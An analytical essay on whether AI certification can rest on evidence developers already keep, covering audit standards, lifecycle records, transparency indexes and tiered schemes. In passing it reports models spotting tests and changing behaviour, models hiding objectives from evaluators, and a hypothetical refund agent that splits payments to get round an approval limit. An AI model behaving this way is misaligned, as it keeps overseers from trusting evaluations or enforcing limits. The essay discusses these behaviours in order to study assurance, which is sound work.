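# Is AI certification feasible with the evidence developers already hold?

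## What AI certification is and what evidence it needs

AI certification is a formal statement by an independent body that an AI system, or the organisation behind it, meets a stated standard. Similar certificates have long been common in other industries. A company can be certified for how it manages quality (ISO 9001) or its effects on the environment (ISO 14001), and customers rely on the certificate without inspecting the company themselves.

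Certificates are useful because buyers know much less than sellers about the product. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021), in *AI Certification*, distinguish two kinds of properties that buyers struggle to observe. Some, such as bias, show up only across many observations, so a single customer is unlikely to spot them. Others can't be observed from outside at all. For example, a customer can't learn how thoroughly a developer tested a chatbot before release by talking to it. A certifier can gather the many observations and inspect the developer's internal processes.

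People disagree about whether anyone could certify the most capable AI systems today. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) presents both the objection that organisations lack the measurement infrastructure and the reply that frontier developers, the companies building general-purpose models that are among the most capable in existence, already hold most of the evidence. The answer depends largely on what counts as evidence and what a certifier has to do with it.

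### Evaluation, audit, assurance and certification

An evaluation measures something about a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. For example, a developer might ask its model a thousand medical questions and score the answers. The developer can do this alone, without having to compare the score with any standard.

An audit is a systematic examination of records, systems and practices by a qualified party, and it may or may not lead to a certificate. *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020), the vocabulary two international standards bodies publish for this field, adds that the requirements must be set before the auditor looks for information that bears on them. Audits differ in depth, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) grades them in four AI Assurance Levels.

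Assurance is the wider activity of giving people justified confidence in a claim about a system. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) treats it as measuring, evaluating and communicating trustworthiness, which the developer, the deployer (the organisation using the system in its own products or work) or an outside firm can do. Accountants use the word more strictly and require three separate parties. *The five elements*, guidance from the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales (ICAEW), identifies them as the practitioner who checks the information, the party responsible for it, and at least one other user of the report. The *International Framework for Assurance Engagements* (2022), from the Malaysian accountancy body (MIA), also requires a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a written report. Under the stricter usage, a developer that tests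 its own model and publishes the result has not given assurance.

Certification is the final step, in which an outside body attests to a conclusion. ISO/IEC calls the same statement a "declaration" when the developer makes it about itself, even with help from a hired consultant who works under the developer's control. Accreditation confirms that the certifier is competent and impartial.

Labels in the AI field do not reliably follow these distinctions. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 on AI audits that examine how the parts of a system work together. They compared these with aerospace practice, where the auditor is external, the process follows a standard, and the evidence comes from tests at the level where the faults occur. They found large gaps against these expectations, and 65.5% of the 58 documents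 proposed an audit approach instead of applying an existing one. The review covers only one type of audit and its searches ended in November 2024, so it does not give a full picture of current practice. It is still a good reason to check who carried out any "AI audit" and against what criteria.

### From a claim to a certificate

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that handles customer complaints, and claims that the agent never pays a refund above £200 without a human's approval.

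A certification scheme has to turn that claim into a criterion that someone can test, such as no unapproved refund above £200 in 10,000 simulated conversations and none in the past six months of live use. The evidence is the simulation results, the payment logs and the approval records. An assessor checks it, perhaps by rerunning some of the simulations and tracing a sample of payments to the people who approved them. In the ISO/IEC scheme, the company receives a certificate only after a review of the assessor's work and a decision that the company has demonstrated that it meets the requirement. Repeated checks, called surveillance, then keep the certificate valid. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) also recommends settling the claims first, then working out what evidence and which validation methods each of them needs.

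The chain can fail in two ways that Cihon and colleagues take from management research. In the first, the certificate is wrong because the assessor relied on a log from which someone had removed the agent's £500 refunds. In the second, the certificate is accurate but useless. The agent never pays more than £200 at once, but it has learned to settle a £600 complaint in three instalments. Better checking fixes only the first failure, because the second lies in the criterion.

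To guard against the first failure, Cihon and colleagues recommend that assessors return repeatedly and use their own evidence as well as the applicant's documents. Under this recommendation, the records developers already hold would not be enough for certification. Some of the evidence would have to come from the assessor, even if the assessor produced it with the developer's own test.

The ISO/IEC vocabulary distinguishes verification, which confirms that a claim about past events is true, from validation, which confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. An auditor can use the refund logs to verify what the agent did last winter. A retailer thinking of installing it next spring needs validation, and by then the developer may have changed the underlying model. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose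 that findings lapse automatically once their key assumptions no longer hold.

### Lifecycle evidence

Lifecycle evidence means the records that people and software make while an AI system is designed, trained, tested, released, used and retired. Papakonstantinou and colleagues list six kinds that they say frontier developers already produce. The examples in the table are invented to show what an assessor might find.

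| Kind of record | What it captures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment evaluation | How a model performs on set tests before release | A score on 500 chemistry questions, with the model version and the exact prompts |
| Red-teaming output | What testers achieved when they tried to make the system misbehave | A transcript in which a tester talks a chatbot into drafting a fraudulent email |
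| Monitoring log | What the system did in use | A time-stamped list of every file an agent opened |
| Incident record | Something that went wrong, and the response | A report that a chatbot gave a patient the wrong dose, with the date of the fix |
| Governance document | Who decided what, and under which rules | Minutes of the meeting that approved a release |
| Compliance file | How the organisation meets a legal or contractual duty | The technical documentation that a regulator may ask to inspect |

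These records suit different kinds of audit. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) borrows a distinction between process audits, which examine a provider's governance and quality management, and technology-oriented audits, which examine what the system can do. Minutes and compliance files are evidence for process audits, but an organisation can keep excellent minutes and still release a badly tested model. Test scores and red-team transcripts are evidence for technology-oriented audits.

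Brundage and colleagues cite tests of this kind that found safety issues, which developers then fixed before release. The tests were run by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### Output evidence and outcome evidence

Output evidence comes from testing a model or system in controlled settings, and includes benchmark scores and refusal rates. Outcome evidence shows the good and bad effects a deployed system has on people and institutions. Papakonstantinou and colleagues base much of their case for certification on this distinction, and complain that almost all current evaluation measures only outputs.

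If an AI tutor for schoolchildren answers 95% of algebra questions correctly, that is output evidence. It is very weak evidence about outcomes, such as whether children who use the tutor learn more algebra, because a tutor that is always right may simply do their homework for them. Finding out whether they learn more requires following them and comparing them with pupils who did not have the tutor. The school is better placed to do that than the company that trained the model.

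The six kinds of record do not divide neatly into output evidence and outcome evidence. Evaluations and red-teaming outputs are output evidence. Incident records are outcome evidence, but they cover only harm that someone noticed and reported. Monitoring logs come from real use but mostly capture the system's behaviour. For example, a log can show that the tutor gave 40,000 explanations without showing that anyone understood one. A developer might therefore hold all six kinds of record and still have almost no evidence of whether its product does any good.

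Whether a model's outputs are enough evidence depends on what is being certified. They can be enough to certify that a model refuses requests for malware at a stated rate under a stated test, but not that an AI tutor benefits pupils.

### Sufficient and appropriate evidence

Financial auditors have long had to decide when a company's own records are good enough to rely on. In the United States, *AS 1105*, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of public companies, requires an auditor to obtain "sufficient appropriate audit evidence" before giving an opinion.

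Sufficiency concerns the quantity of evidence. An auditor needs more evidence when the risk of a serious misstatement is greater, and less corroboration when the evidence is better. But more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. For example, if a safety test is badly designed, an auditor who has seen a thousand runs will learn little more from another ten thousand.

Appropriateness is the quality of evidence, which the standard divides into relevance and reliability. Evidence is relevant if it bears on the assertion being tested, which depends on how the auditor designed the procedure, when it took place and how finely the information is broken down. Reliability depends on where the evidence came from. Evidence is more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company rather than from internal sources alone, when auditors obtain it directly rather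 than second-hand, and when it is an original rather than a copy. For information the company produced, auditors must test its accuracy and completeness, or test the controls meant to guarantee them. Asking staff is never enough by itself to establish that a control works.

The standard also cautions that people may carry out a procedure differently when an auditor is watching. AI poses a similar problem. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that frontier models are increasingly able to detect when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour.

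These rules are under revision. On 5 August 2026 the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes auditing standards for use around the world, opened a consultation that runs until 15 December. *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework* (IAASB, 2026) describes the proposals, which include a new definition of audit evidence for a digital environment and stricter requirements for judging whether evidence is relevant and reliable. The board chose broad principles over rules for particular technologies, which should make the ideas easier to apply to AI.

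Financial auditors test accounts against an established reporting framework, so everyone knows roughly what "revenue" means. By contrast, the UK government's roadmap describes technical standards for AI as still developing, so it is unclear what requirements AI systems should meet. The roadmap also excludes the certification of AI products from its scope.

### Six questions to ask of any record

The auditor's rule, together with the purpose of a certificate, yields six questions for any piece of lifecycle evidence.

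1. **Does the record exist?** No audit can rest on a test that nobody ran. The absence may also be hard to notice: Brundage and colleagues use the name "completeness problem" for the difficulty of confirming that a company has disclosed every relevant system, training run and governance process.

2. **Was it kept?** An agent's log may exist on Monday and be gone by the end of the month. If the certificate covers six months of use, the auditor needs six months of logs, along with a note of which model version was running when.

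3. **Can an outsider see it?** Evidence that an auditor cannot reach is of no use to a certifier. Assurance firms told the UK government that lack of access is a barrier to their work; the roadmap's explanations include commercial confidentiality and clients' fear of exposing their systems by sharing too much. A consortium set up under that roadmap has the job of mapping what information assurers need, according to techUK's *One year on*, a September 2026 event notice from the technology trade body.

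4. **Is it authentic?** Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade a record by the strongest adversary it survives. An AI agent's own account of what it did survives none. A log under the provider's control is safe from the agent but not from the provider. If an external witness holds a digital fingerprint of the log, later tampering becomes detectable, though the provider could still have invented the entries beforehand. To exclude that as well, the record has to come from protected hardware that vouches for how it was made.

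5. **Is it comparable across organisations?** *AS 1105* does not ask this, because shared accounting rules have largely settled it. A certificate needs it all the same. If one developer counts a polite half-answer as a refusal and another does not, their refusal rates cannot meet, or miss, the same threshold. Standardised verification, meaning independent checks of evidence against common criteria, is supposed to remove such differences.

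6. **Does it support the claim?** This is the auditor's test of relevance, and a perfectly authentic record can fail it. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a provider of verification tools that monitored 3,413 public web addresses and had to exclude 82 because its reading of them may have been partial. In 74 of those cases it had received exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the point at which its software stopped reading. A fingerprint of such a page would be genuine, and would prove something only about the part that the software read. They therefore want every important record to state whether the observation finished, what population it came from and what was left out.

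A "no" to any of the first five questions can disqualify a record, but the sixth deserves the most scrutiny because a developer can satisfy the first five and still offer evidence about outputs to support a claim about outcomes.

The dispute over feasibility is about which of these six questions need new measurement tools and which need only common rules and independent checking. Retention and access seem to need only rules, since a company can store a log for longer or let an auditor read it without inventing anything. Authenticity is less clear, because signing a log is routine engineering but protecting against fabrication at the source is harder. Comparability may need only an agreed test, if a suitable one exists. Common rules are not enough where nobody has measured how a system affects the people who use it, because there are no measurements to standardise yet.

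## The objection and the reply as arguments

Papakonstantinou and colleagues state the feasibility objection in one sentence and answer it in one paragraph. Other researchers have argued for the objection at much greater length, and the reply has to succeed against their version too.

### The feasibility objection

The simplest complaint is that developers keep poor records. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, review research on AI audits and find that developers often regard documenting their data and tests as optional and time-consuming. Many also lack effective logging, and the rules on what to record are less clear than in a field such as healthcare. A company could fix most of this by improving its documentation and logging.

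Records made for another purpose are harder to fix. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025), in *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, tried to certify EmoPy, an open-source program that detects emotions in faces, as used in an interactive film installation. They chose it partly because its documentation was thorough. They assessed it on reliability and fairness, two of the six dimensions in a catalogue of questions from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, and it qualified on neither. On reliability, it lacked robustness tests and some documents, which its developers could have supplied. On fairness, nobody had defined which groups to compare or by what metric.

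The gaps remained because the original team had moved on. A frontier developer with its staff still in place would do better. But no assessor can standardise a measurement that nobody has defined, so the fairness result is a small example of the feasibility objection.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) go further in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, arguing that no amount of today's evidence would be enough for some claims. Laws and policies increasingly require assurance that a model lacks certain properties, such as a hidden objective, but evaluations and red-teaming record only its behaviour. A model that conceals an objective during testing produces the same results as a model that never had one.

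How much this matters depends on how well a model can conceal a hidden objective. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has one. A model without a hidden objective passes the test 99% of the time, and a model with one passes 90% of the time. After a pass, the assessor should lower the estimate from 10% to about 9.2%. Repeating the test ten thousand times would barely help, since a model that can conceal its objective once can probably do so again.

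Seth and Sankarapu also compare the level of access to a model that a governance instrument's claims presume with the highest level that outside evaluators routinely get. The levels rise from watching the model's behaviour, through reading its documentation, to inspecting its internals. Outsiders can check a claim only if their access is at least the level it presumes. None of the seven instruments that Seth and Sankarapu examine most closely meets this condition for all its claims. Their ratings are partly judgement calls, and they checked only four of the 21 entries in their full inventory against the original text.

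They consider behavioural tests sufficient for claims about bias, robustness or whether a model has some capability. They also discuss the reply that regulators of aircraft and medical devices already act on probabilistic evidence from tests. They answer that physics and chemistry limit how a wing or a pacemaker can fail, and that frontier AI has no comparable limits yet. They would substantially revise their position if evaluators began routinely catching hidden objectives before release without looking inside the model.

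### Older doubts about opacity and change

Earlier critics worried less about infrastructure than about whether AI could be certified at all. Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024), in *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, interviewed 15 experts from German-speaking countries about "explainable AI", methods for showing why a model produced a given output. Most of the experts expected these methods to be at best a helpful addition to certification.

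One interviewee explained that the usual approach fails for a model that has learned its own rules. Safety engineers assume that a result on a well-chosen test case carries over to similar cases, and that software from a competent programmer will not fail in completely unpredictable ways. Such a model undermines both assumptions, because no programmer wrote its rules and it is hard to tell which inputs count as similar.

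The other long-standing worry is that an AI system can change after it is certified. Verma and colleagues give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter and was posting racist messages within 24 hours of its release in 2016. A certificate issued at its release would have been worthless within a day. Even when a model does not learn from its users, retraining can change its behaviour, and Autischer and colleagues conclude that certifiers would have to keep re-evaluating it.

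Pointing to existing records solves neither problem, because a developer with perfect records would still face both. Certifying outcomes does avoid the problem of opacity. A school can find out whether pupils learn more with an AI tutor without knowing how the tutor works. This is an advantage of the approach Papakonstantinou and colleagues favour, but the approach depends on outcome evidence, which is the scarcest kind, and it cannot rule out a rare failure that has not happened yet.

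### The existing-evidence reply

The reply has four premises.

1. Frontier developers already produce substantial relevant evidence, of the six kinds described above.
2. Certification therefore does not require new instruments. Its task is to standardise this evidence, verify it independently and package it so that buyers and regulators can compare firms.
3. Certificates come in tiers that match cost to ambition. The base tier relies on evidence that many responsible organisations already generate, and higher tiers require progressively stronger evidence of outcomes.
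4. Today's measurement tools set the starting level. As measures of benefit mature and audit capacity grows, the scheme revises its thresholds in regular update cycles.

The paper by Papakonstantinou and colleagues comes from the Digital Trust Council, which has a stake in whether AI certification is feasible. The council's founder, Catherine Feldman, is a co-author and, according to her profile at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, leads an international effort to develop AI certifications. This is a reason to ask what supports each premise, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

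### Who holds the evidence

The sentence listing what frontier labs produce has no citation. The paper makes a very similar claim earlier, that leading organisations run extensive evaluations, invest in red-teaming and maintain monitoring systems. It cites one source for that claim, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), in which eight experts graded eight AI companies on their safety practices.

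The index supports the claim only for some companies. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, C+, and Alibaba Cloud received the lowest, D-. The index found a clear divide between the top three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) and the other five, and attributed it partly to "weak evidence of systematic safety processes". It recommended that DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud establish and publish system cards and basic model evaluations, which are among the records that premise 1 assumes exist.

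Low grades do not prove that records are missing. The experts worked from public material and a survey that five of the eight companies answered, so a company that tests thoroughly and publishes little would have scored badly. The index is therefore weak evidence either way. It shows that a few companies have a good deal of evidence to give an assessor, but not what the others keep in their files.

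Little had improved by the following summer. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies, and its reviewers advised four of them to publish a full safety framework, which sets out the risks a developer tests for and what it will do about them. The reviewers also found that xAI had no data on whether its models could do AI research. According to the institute's summary, no company scored above C+ on risk assessment, and four received an F.

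A defender could reply that some of these companies are not really at the frontier. Premise 1 may well be true then, but only of very few firms, so it gives little support to premise 3, that "many responsible organizations" already generate the evidence for the base tier. Nothing about three well-funded laboratories shows that many organisations do this. If "responsible" organisations are defined as those that keep such records, they all have the evidence by definition, but we still wouldn't know how many there are.

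Most organisations that might want a certificate are deployers. An insurer, for example, might build a claims-handling agent on a rented model. The insurer has the payment logs and customer complaints, but the developer has the tests it ran before release and may never see a claim. All the evidence could exist without either company holding enough of it to certify the agent.

### From existing evidence to sufficient evidence

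According to premise 2, because the evidence exists, certifiers only need to standardise and verify it. This follows only if the evidence is also sufficient. In aviation, existence and sufficiency are separate questions. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that under DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, a record must support the specific objective for which the applicant cites it, pass review by someone who did not produce it, and agree with the other records.

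Papakonstantinou and colleagues claim only that the evidence is substantial and relevant, but the conclusion that no new instrumentation is needed requires the evidence to be sufficient. Even the top-graded companies may not have enough. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers advised both Anthropic and Google DeepMind to move beyond fragmented evaluations of weak validity, meaning tests that may not measure what they are supposed to. Common rules would not make such tests valid, though they would make them comparable.

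Independent verification is also more work than it sounds. Two of the experts Fresz and colleagues interviewed said that certifiers have so far checked whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard and assumed that the evidence is correct. With AI, that assumption is risky even when everyone is honest, because an explanation method can wrongly explain a model's decision. An assessor would have to examine how the manufacturer generated the evidence, which requires AI expertise.

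In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), a follow-up to the EmoPy trial, the same research group modified the system to address the shortcomings it had found and completed a full cycle of self-certification. Technical testing exposed reliability problems that a review of the documentation alone could have missed. In that case, new tests helped determine whether the existing documents described the system correctly.

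Certification also needs someone to verify the evidence. The Schwartz Reisman Institute (2024) at the University of Toronto made an early version of the existing-evidence reply about certifiers, saying that trusted certification bodies were already in place. It added that the readiness of AI standards was uncertain, demand limited and investment minimal. The UK government says that third-party assurance faces problems that restrict its growth and quality. According to the law firm Burges Salmon's summary of the policy, the government plans to begin with professional certification for individual assessors, and treats certifying assurance processes and accrediting firms as longer-term goals.

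None of this refutes premise 2 for claims that existing tests support, such as claims about refusal rates. Agreeing on a common way to count refusals mostly requires writing rules, but it will take research to settle how to measure whether a chatbot makes lonely people lonelier.

### Tiers and rising thresholds

Premise 3 is about cost, but it also narrows premise 2. If higher tiers require outcome evidence that few organisations collect, somebody will have to develop the measures and pay for the studies. The claim that certification needs no new instruments then applies only to the base tier.

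Premise 4 is a plan for improving the standard. It would let a scheme start before the measures are perfect, which is sensible because demanding perfect measures first would rule out certification almost anywhere. But Papakonstantinou and colleagues do not say what would trigger a revision or how long one should take. The operators of a scheme that depends on fees from the companies it certifies might also be reluctant to raise a threshold that many of those companies would then miss.

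Revising the standard also does not address changes to the product. To cover a new model released under an old certificate, the scheme would need a separate rule, such as the automatic lapse that Brundage and colleagues propose.

### The reply against the paper's own diagnosis

The paper's earlier sections argue that current evaluation cannot support trust in AI, and much of that argument is about the evidence the reply relies on.

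The first complaint is that evaluators test models instead of deployed systems. A system's effects depend largely on who uses it, for what purpose and with what oversight, and a model evaluation leaves all of that out. Standardising model evaluations would improve comparisons between models, but a buyer of the insurer's claims agent would still not know how the agent performs.

The complaint about gaming is more damaging. The reply lists pre-deployment evaluations and red-teaming results as existing evidence, but Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that these results may point in the wrong direction because models can recognise tests. An assessor can allow for imprecision by demanding a wider margin of safety, but that does not correct for bias that differs from model to model. Suppose two models each refuse 99% of dangerous requests in the same test, but one refuses only 80% when it detects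 no sign of a test. The test would give them the same grade.

The paper seems to contradict itself on monitoring. It counts monitoring logs and incident records among the evidence that frontier labs already produce, but also describes post-deployment monitoring as "largely absent". Both statements can be true if developers log what their systems do but nobody tracks what happens to the people who use them. Another possible reading is that companies have logs but no shared system for collecting and comparing them.

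More work is needed on either reading. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) sets out gaps, barriers and open questions in this area, based on three practitioner workshops and a literature review. NIST, the US standards agency that published the report, describes the field as fragmented. Papakonstantinou and colleagues themselves cite work by Ojewale and colleagues, who interviewed 35 audit practitioners and analysed 435 tools. Many of the tools helped with evaluation but did not provide what auditors would need to turn findings into accountability.

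The last complaint is that there is no mature, widely adopted way to measure whether an AI system benefits the people it affects. On this point, the paper's diagnosis matches the feasibility objection. According to the paper, the underlying research exists in fields such as wellbeing and health, but nobody has yet turned it into practical instruments. Doing so is a large part of building measurement infrastructure.

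The paper also describes an incentive that could lead companies to keep fewer records. A company that documents a weakness helps regulators, plaintiffs and competitors find it, and a risk the company documents but doesn't address can harm it more than one it never wrote down. This argument is about publishing the records, whereas a certifier could read them in confidence. A company's lawyers might still worry that a court could order it to hand over the records.

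### Ten governance instruments compared

Papakonstantinou and colleagues also ask whether existing instruments do what certification would do. They chose ten for variety, including laws, management standards, a benchmark, and a consumer label. They used published documents to score each as strong, partial, or none on dimensions taken from the ISO/IEC vocabulary, research on algorithmic audits, and certification in other sectors.

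| Instrument | Scored strong | Scored partial | Scored none |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO recommendation and assessment tools | Measurement, credibility, legitimacy | Impact, assurance, lifecycle | Market signal |
| OECD AI principles and due diligence guidance | Credibility | Impact, measurement, assurance, lifecycle, legitimacy | Market signal |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Measurement, lifecycle, credibility | Impact, assurance, legitimacy | Market signal |
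| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Assurance, lifecycle, credibility | Impact, measurement, market signal, legitimacy | – |
| ISO/IEC 42001 management standard | Assurance, lifecycle, credibility | Measurement, legitimacy | Impact, market signal |
| HELM Safety benchmark | Measurement | Assurance, lifecycle, credibility | Impact, market signal, legitimacy |
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Measurement, credibility | Impact, assurance, lifecycle, market signal, legitimacy | – |
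| IEEE CertifAIEd | Measurement, assurance, credibility | Impact, lifecycle, market signal, legitimacy | – |
| Digital Trust Label | Measurement, assurance, market signal, credibility | Impact, lifecycle, legitimacy | – |
| Corporate toolchains | Measurement | Impact, lifecycle, credibility | Assurance, market signal, legitimacy |

Seven of the ten instruments score strong on measurement. None scores strong on impact, and only the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss scheme, scores strong on giving buyers a signal they can use. Papakonstantinou and colleagues conclude that an organisation could satisfy ISO/IEC 42001, the AI Act and the NIST framework and still sell a product that benefits nobody. They regard those three as a good foundation for a new certificate.

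The comparison is hard to check. The text refers to eight dimensions, but the table has seven. According to the paper, every score has a documented confidence level, but the paper prints none of them and gives the reasons for the scores only in a companion annex. Eight of the ten instruments score "partial" on impact even though, according to the text, none requires evidence of benefit, so "partial" may mean little more than that the document mentions the subject. The comparison also uses Microsoft's toolbox to represent all corporate toolchains.

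The table grades what instruments cover, so a strong score for measurement doesn't show that any company has made the measurements. It does suggest that a base tier could take its criteria for governance and risk management from existing documents, but there is no strong instrument to draw on for benefit.

### The base tier and the higher tiers

A base-tier certificate might state that a developer ran named tests on a named version of its model and got the listed scores, kept its logs for six months, and handled reported incidents under a written procedure. An assessor could check each statement if the developer has the records. Gaming the tests would not make these statements false, because the model did get those scores, but it would be a problem if the certificate also stated that the model is safe.

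The reply therefore works for a base tier with modest wording, at least for the few companies known to have most of the records. It fails for higher tiers because they need outcome evidence, such as the comparison of pupils with and without the AI tutor, and in most cases nobody has gathered that evidence.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues could answer that they never said otherwise, since they require stronger outcome evidence only for the higher tiers. They argue that organisations invest in what gets measured, so a tier nobody can reach today gives companies a reason to fund the missing studies. They cite graded evidence in medicine and the levels of LEED, a certificate for green buildings, as precedents. This answer is reasonable, but it replaces a claim about existing evidence with a forecast that incentives will produce new evidence, and the higher tiers will stay empty if that forecast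 is wrong.

In that case, certification might do little for the problem it was meant to solve. The paper's complaint is that companies treat the minimum standard as the goal. A base tier that covers processes and test results is another minimum standard. A fair reply is that independent checks would still improve on companies vouching for themselves. How much they would improve on it depends on whether buyers notice which tier a product has reached, and by the paper's own account many buyers decide on price, convenience, speed or brand.

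Claims about hidden objectives do not fit on this ladder. Outcome evidence would not settle them, because a model could behave well throughout its first year in use and act on a hidden objective later. Looking inside the model is more promising. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But the researchers had access to the model's internals, which independent evaluators do not get under current rules, and catching deceptive answers in an experiment is easier than showing that a model has no hidden objective. If such methods cannot be made reproducible, Seth and Sankarapu want governments to narrow the claims they ask developers to substantiate. A certifier could follow the same rule and leave hidden objectives out of the certificate.

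## What published documents and surveys show organisations produce

Whether certification can start from existing records depends on how many organisations have them. Outsiders learn this mostly from what companies publish, which two groups of researchers regularly score. Both groups cover developers, and researchers have studied deployers much less.

### What developers disclose

Researchers from Stanford and three other American universities scored 13 companies on 100 questions about their flagship foundation models, the large models that other products are built on (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*). Of these questions, 34 covered what went into each model, such as data and computing power, 30 covered the model and its tests, and 36 covered its use after release. A company earned a point for each question that its disclosures answered in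 enough detail.

The companies averaged 41 points. IBM scored highest with 95, followed by Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), two smaller firms that sell language models to businesses. Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI scored between 35 and 46. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each.

Companies publish test results more readily than other information. All except Midjourney published evaluations of what their model can do. But only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that would let an outsider rerun the evaluations, and no company adequately reported how much the test questions overlapped with the model's training data. Without that figure, an assessor can't tell whether a model solved a problem or repeated an answer from that data.

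Fewer companies publish evidence about risk than about capability. Four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) reported risk evaluations when they released their models, and outsiders could reproduce only IBM's. Three reported tests of whether their safeguards worked. Wan and colleagues suggest the reason is commercial, since good capability results attract customers while a published risk might help someone sue.

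All 13 companies published a log of changes to their models, which a certifier would need to tie a certificate to a specific version. Six did not disclose how they number and retire versions, so a customer might still struggle to tell which model a certificate covered.

Companies disclose less about what happens after release. On average, they answered 43% of the questions about monitoring, 29% of those about impact and 25% of those about usage. The seven monitoring questions cover matters such as bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who find flaws, and whether the company discloses serious incidents. None covers whether a company keeps logs of what its model did. Six of the seven impact questions are about who uses the model and in which products, and only the seventh calls for an assessment of its benefits. A company could therefore score six out of seven on impact, as IBM and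 Writer did, without holding any outcome evidence.

### What a missing disclosure means

A company loses one point for leaving a question unanswered, whether it is keeping the answer private or doesn't have one. Only IBM and Writer disclosed what their model cost to build, but the other 11 companies presumably know what they spent. By contrast, a company that doesn't disclose the overlap between its training data and its tests may never have measured it.

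The previous edition provides some evidence that companies hold more than they publish. In 2024 the researchers asked companies to write their own reports instead of relying only on public material, and the companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 questions. This supports the existing-evidence reply, since a questionnaire was enough to obtain the information. But some answers did not require any records, such as when several companies explained that they used no human labour to create training data. Companies also became less willing to take part. Fourteen wrote reports in 2024, but only seven of the 23 contacted did so for the 2025 edition, and one that declined said its team was too busy.

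Researchers can also overlook material that is already public. For the six companies that did not write a report, the team searched by hand and also used an AI agent. On 8 to 17 questions per company, the agent found relevant information that the human searchers had missed, and on 4 to 16 it missed information that they had found. Companies then saw their draft scores, and the corrections and new disclosures that followed raised scores by almost ten points on average.

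A high score can also mislead, because a company can earn a point by stating that it lacks some information and naming the party that holds it. IBM scored 80% and Writer 100% on the usage questions, yet both disclosed that they lack information from deployers about how much people use their models and for what. They are like the developer in the earlier insurance example, who may never see a claim.

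The drop from the 2024 average score of 58 may overstate how much disclosure declined within a year, because only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same, many of the others became stricter, and the set of companies changed. Some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 and then stopped. A certifier that relied on voluntary publication could lose its evidence in the same way.

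### Risk assessment and safety frameworks in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index is more recent and relies more on expert judgement. Seven reviewers read evidence collected up to 3 June 2026 and graded nine companies in six areas. The 37 indicators had no fixed weights, so each reviewer decided which mattered most.

The table covers the eight companies that appear in both indexes. The 2026 columns come from the institute, where an overall score of 4.0 is an A. The 2025 columns come from Wan and colleagues and show the share of questions on each subject for which a company earned a point.

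| Company | Overall score (2026) | Risk assessment grade (2026) | Risk questions (2025) | Monitoring questions (2025) | Impact questions (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | 60% | 57% | 29% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | 60% | 71% | 14% |
| Google | 2.01 | C+ | 20% | 43% | 29% |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | 20% | 29% | 14% |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | F | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | 0% | 0% | 0% |
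| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | 0% | 43% | 14% |

Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek do badly in both, although the two teams used different methods a year apart. Google's results differ more, with a share of the top grade for risk assessment but only one of the five points for disclosing risks. Timing may explain part of this, because Wan and colleagues counted a risk evaluation only if the company published it when it released the model. The institute also had Google DeepMind's answers to a survey. A certifier could use a report that was published late or shared only in private.

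According to the institute, the three leading companies have documented processes for evaluating dangerous capabilities. They test versions of a model that comply with any request, which helps show what the model could do if its safeguards failed. They also work with outside testers and run bug bounties. Meta is slightly behind them, and the other five companies gave reviewers little to assess.

Even the leading companies lack some evidence. The institute found no company that had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model it assessed. Such a trial compares how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model's help. It comes closer to outcome evidence than a benchmark because it measures what people manage to do, not only what the model writes. Only OpenAI disclosed how its external tests related to internal use, and it said that outsiders finished testing only after its own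 staff had used the model broadly for a period.

The index's "Current Harms" section also contains less outcome evidence than its name suggests. Four of its nine indicators are benchmarks, and three more concern technical or privacy protections. A new indicator covers serious incidents and how companies responded. Reviewers noted that serious harm from deployed products occurs alongside high benchmark scores. The institute warns that it probably understates the harm because it relies on benchmarks and documented incidents.

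The safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published rarely give numerical thresholds. If a framework promises stronger safeguards once a model gives "meaningful assistance" with a cyberattack, it lacks a criterion for certification. An assessor must decide what "meaningful" means before determining whether the developer kept that promise.

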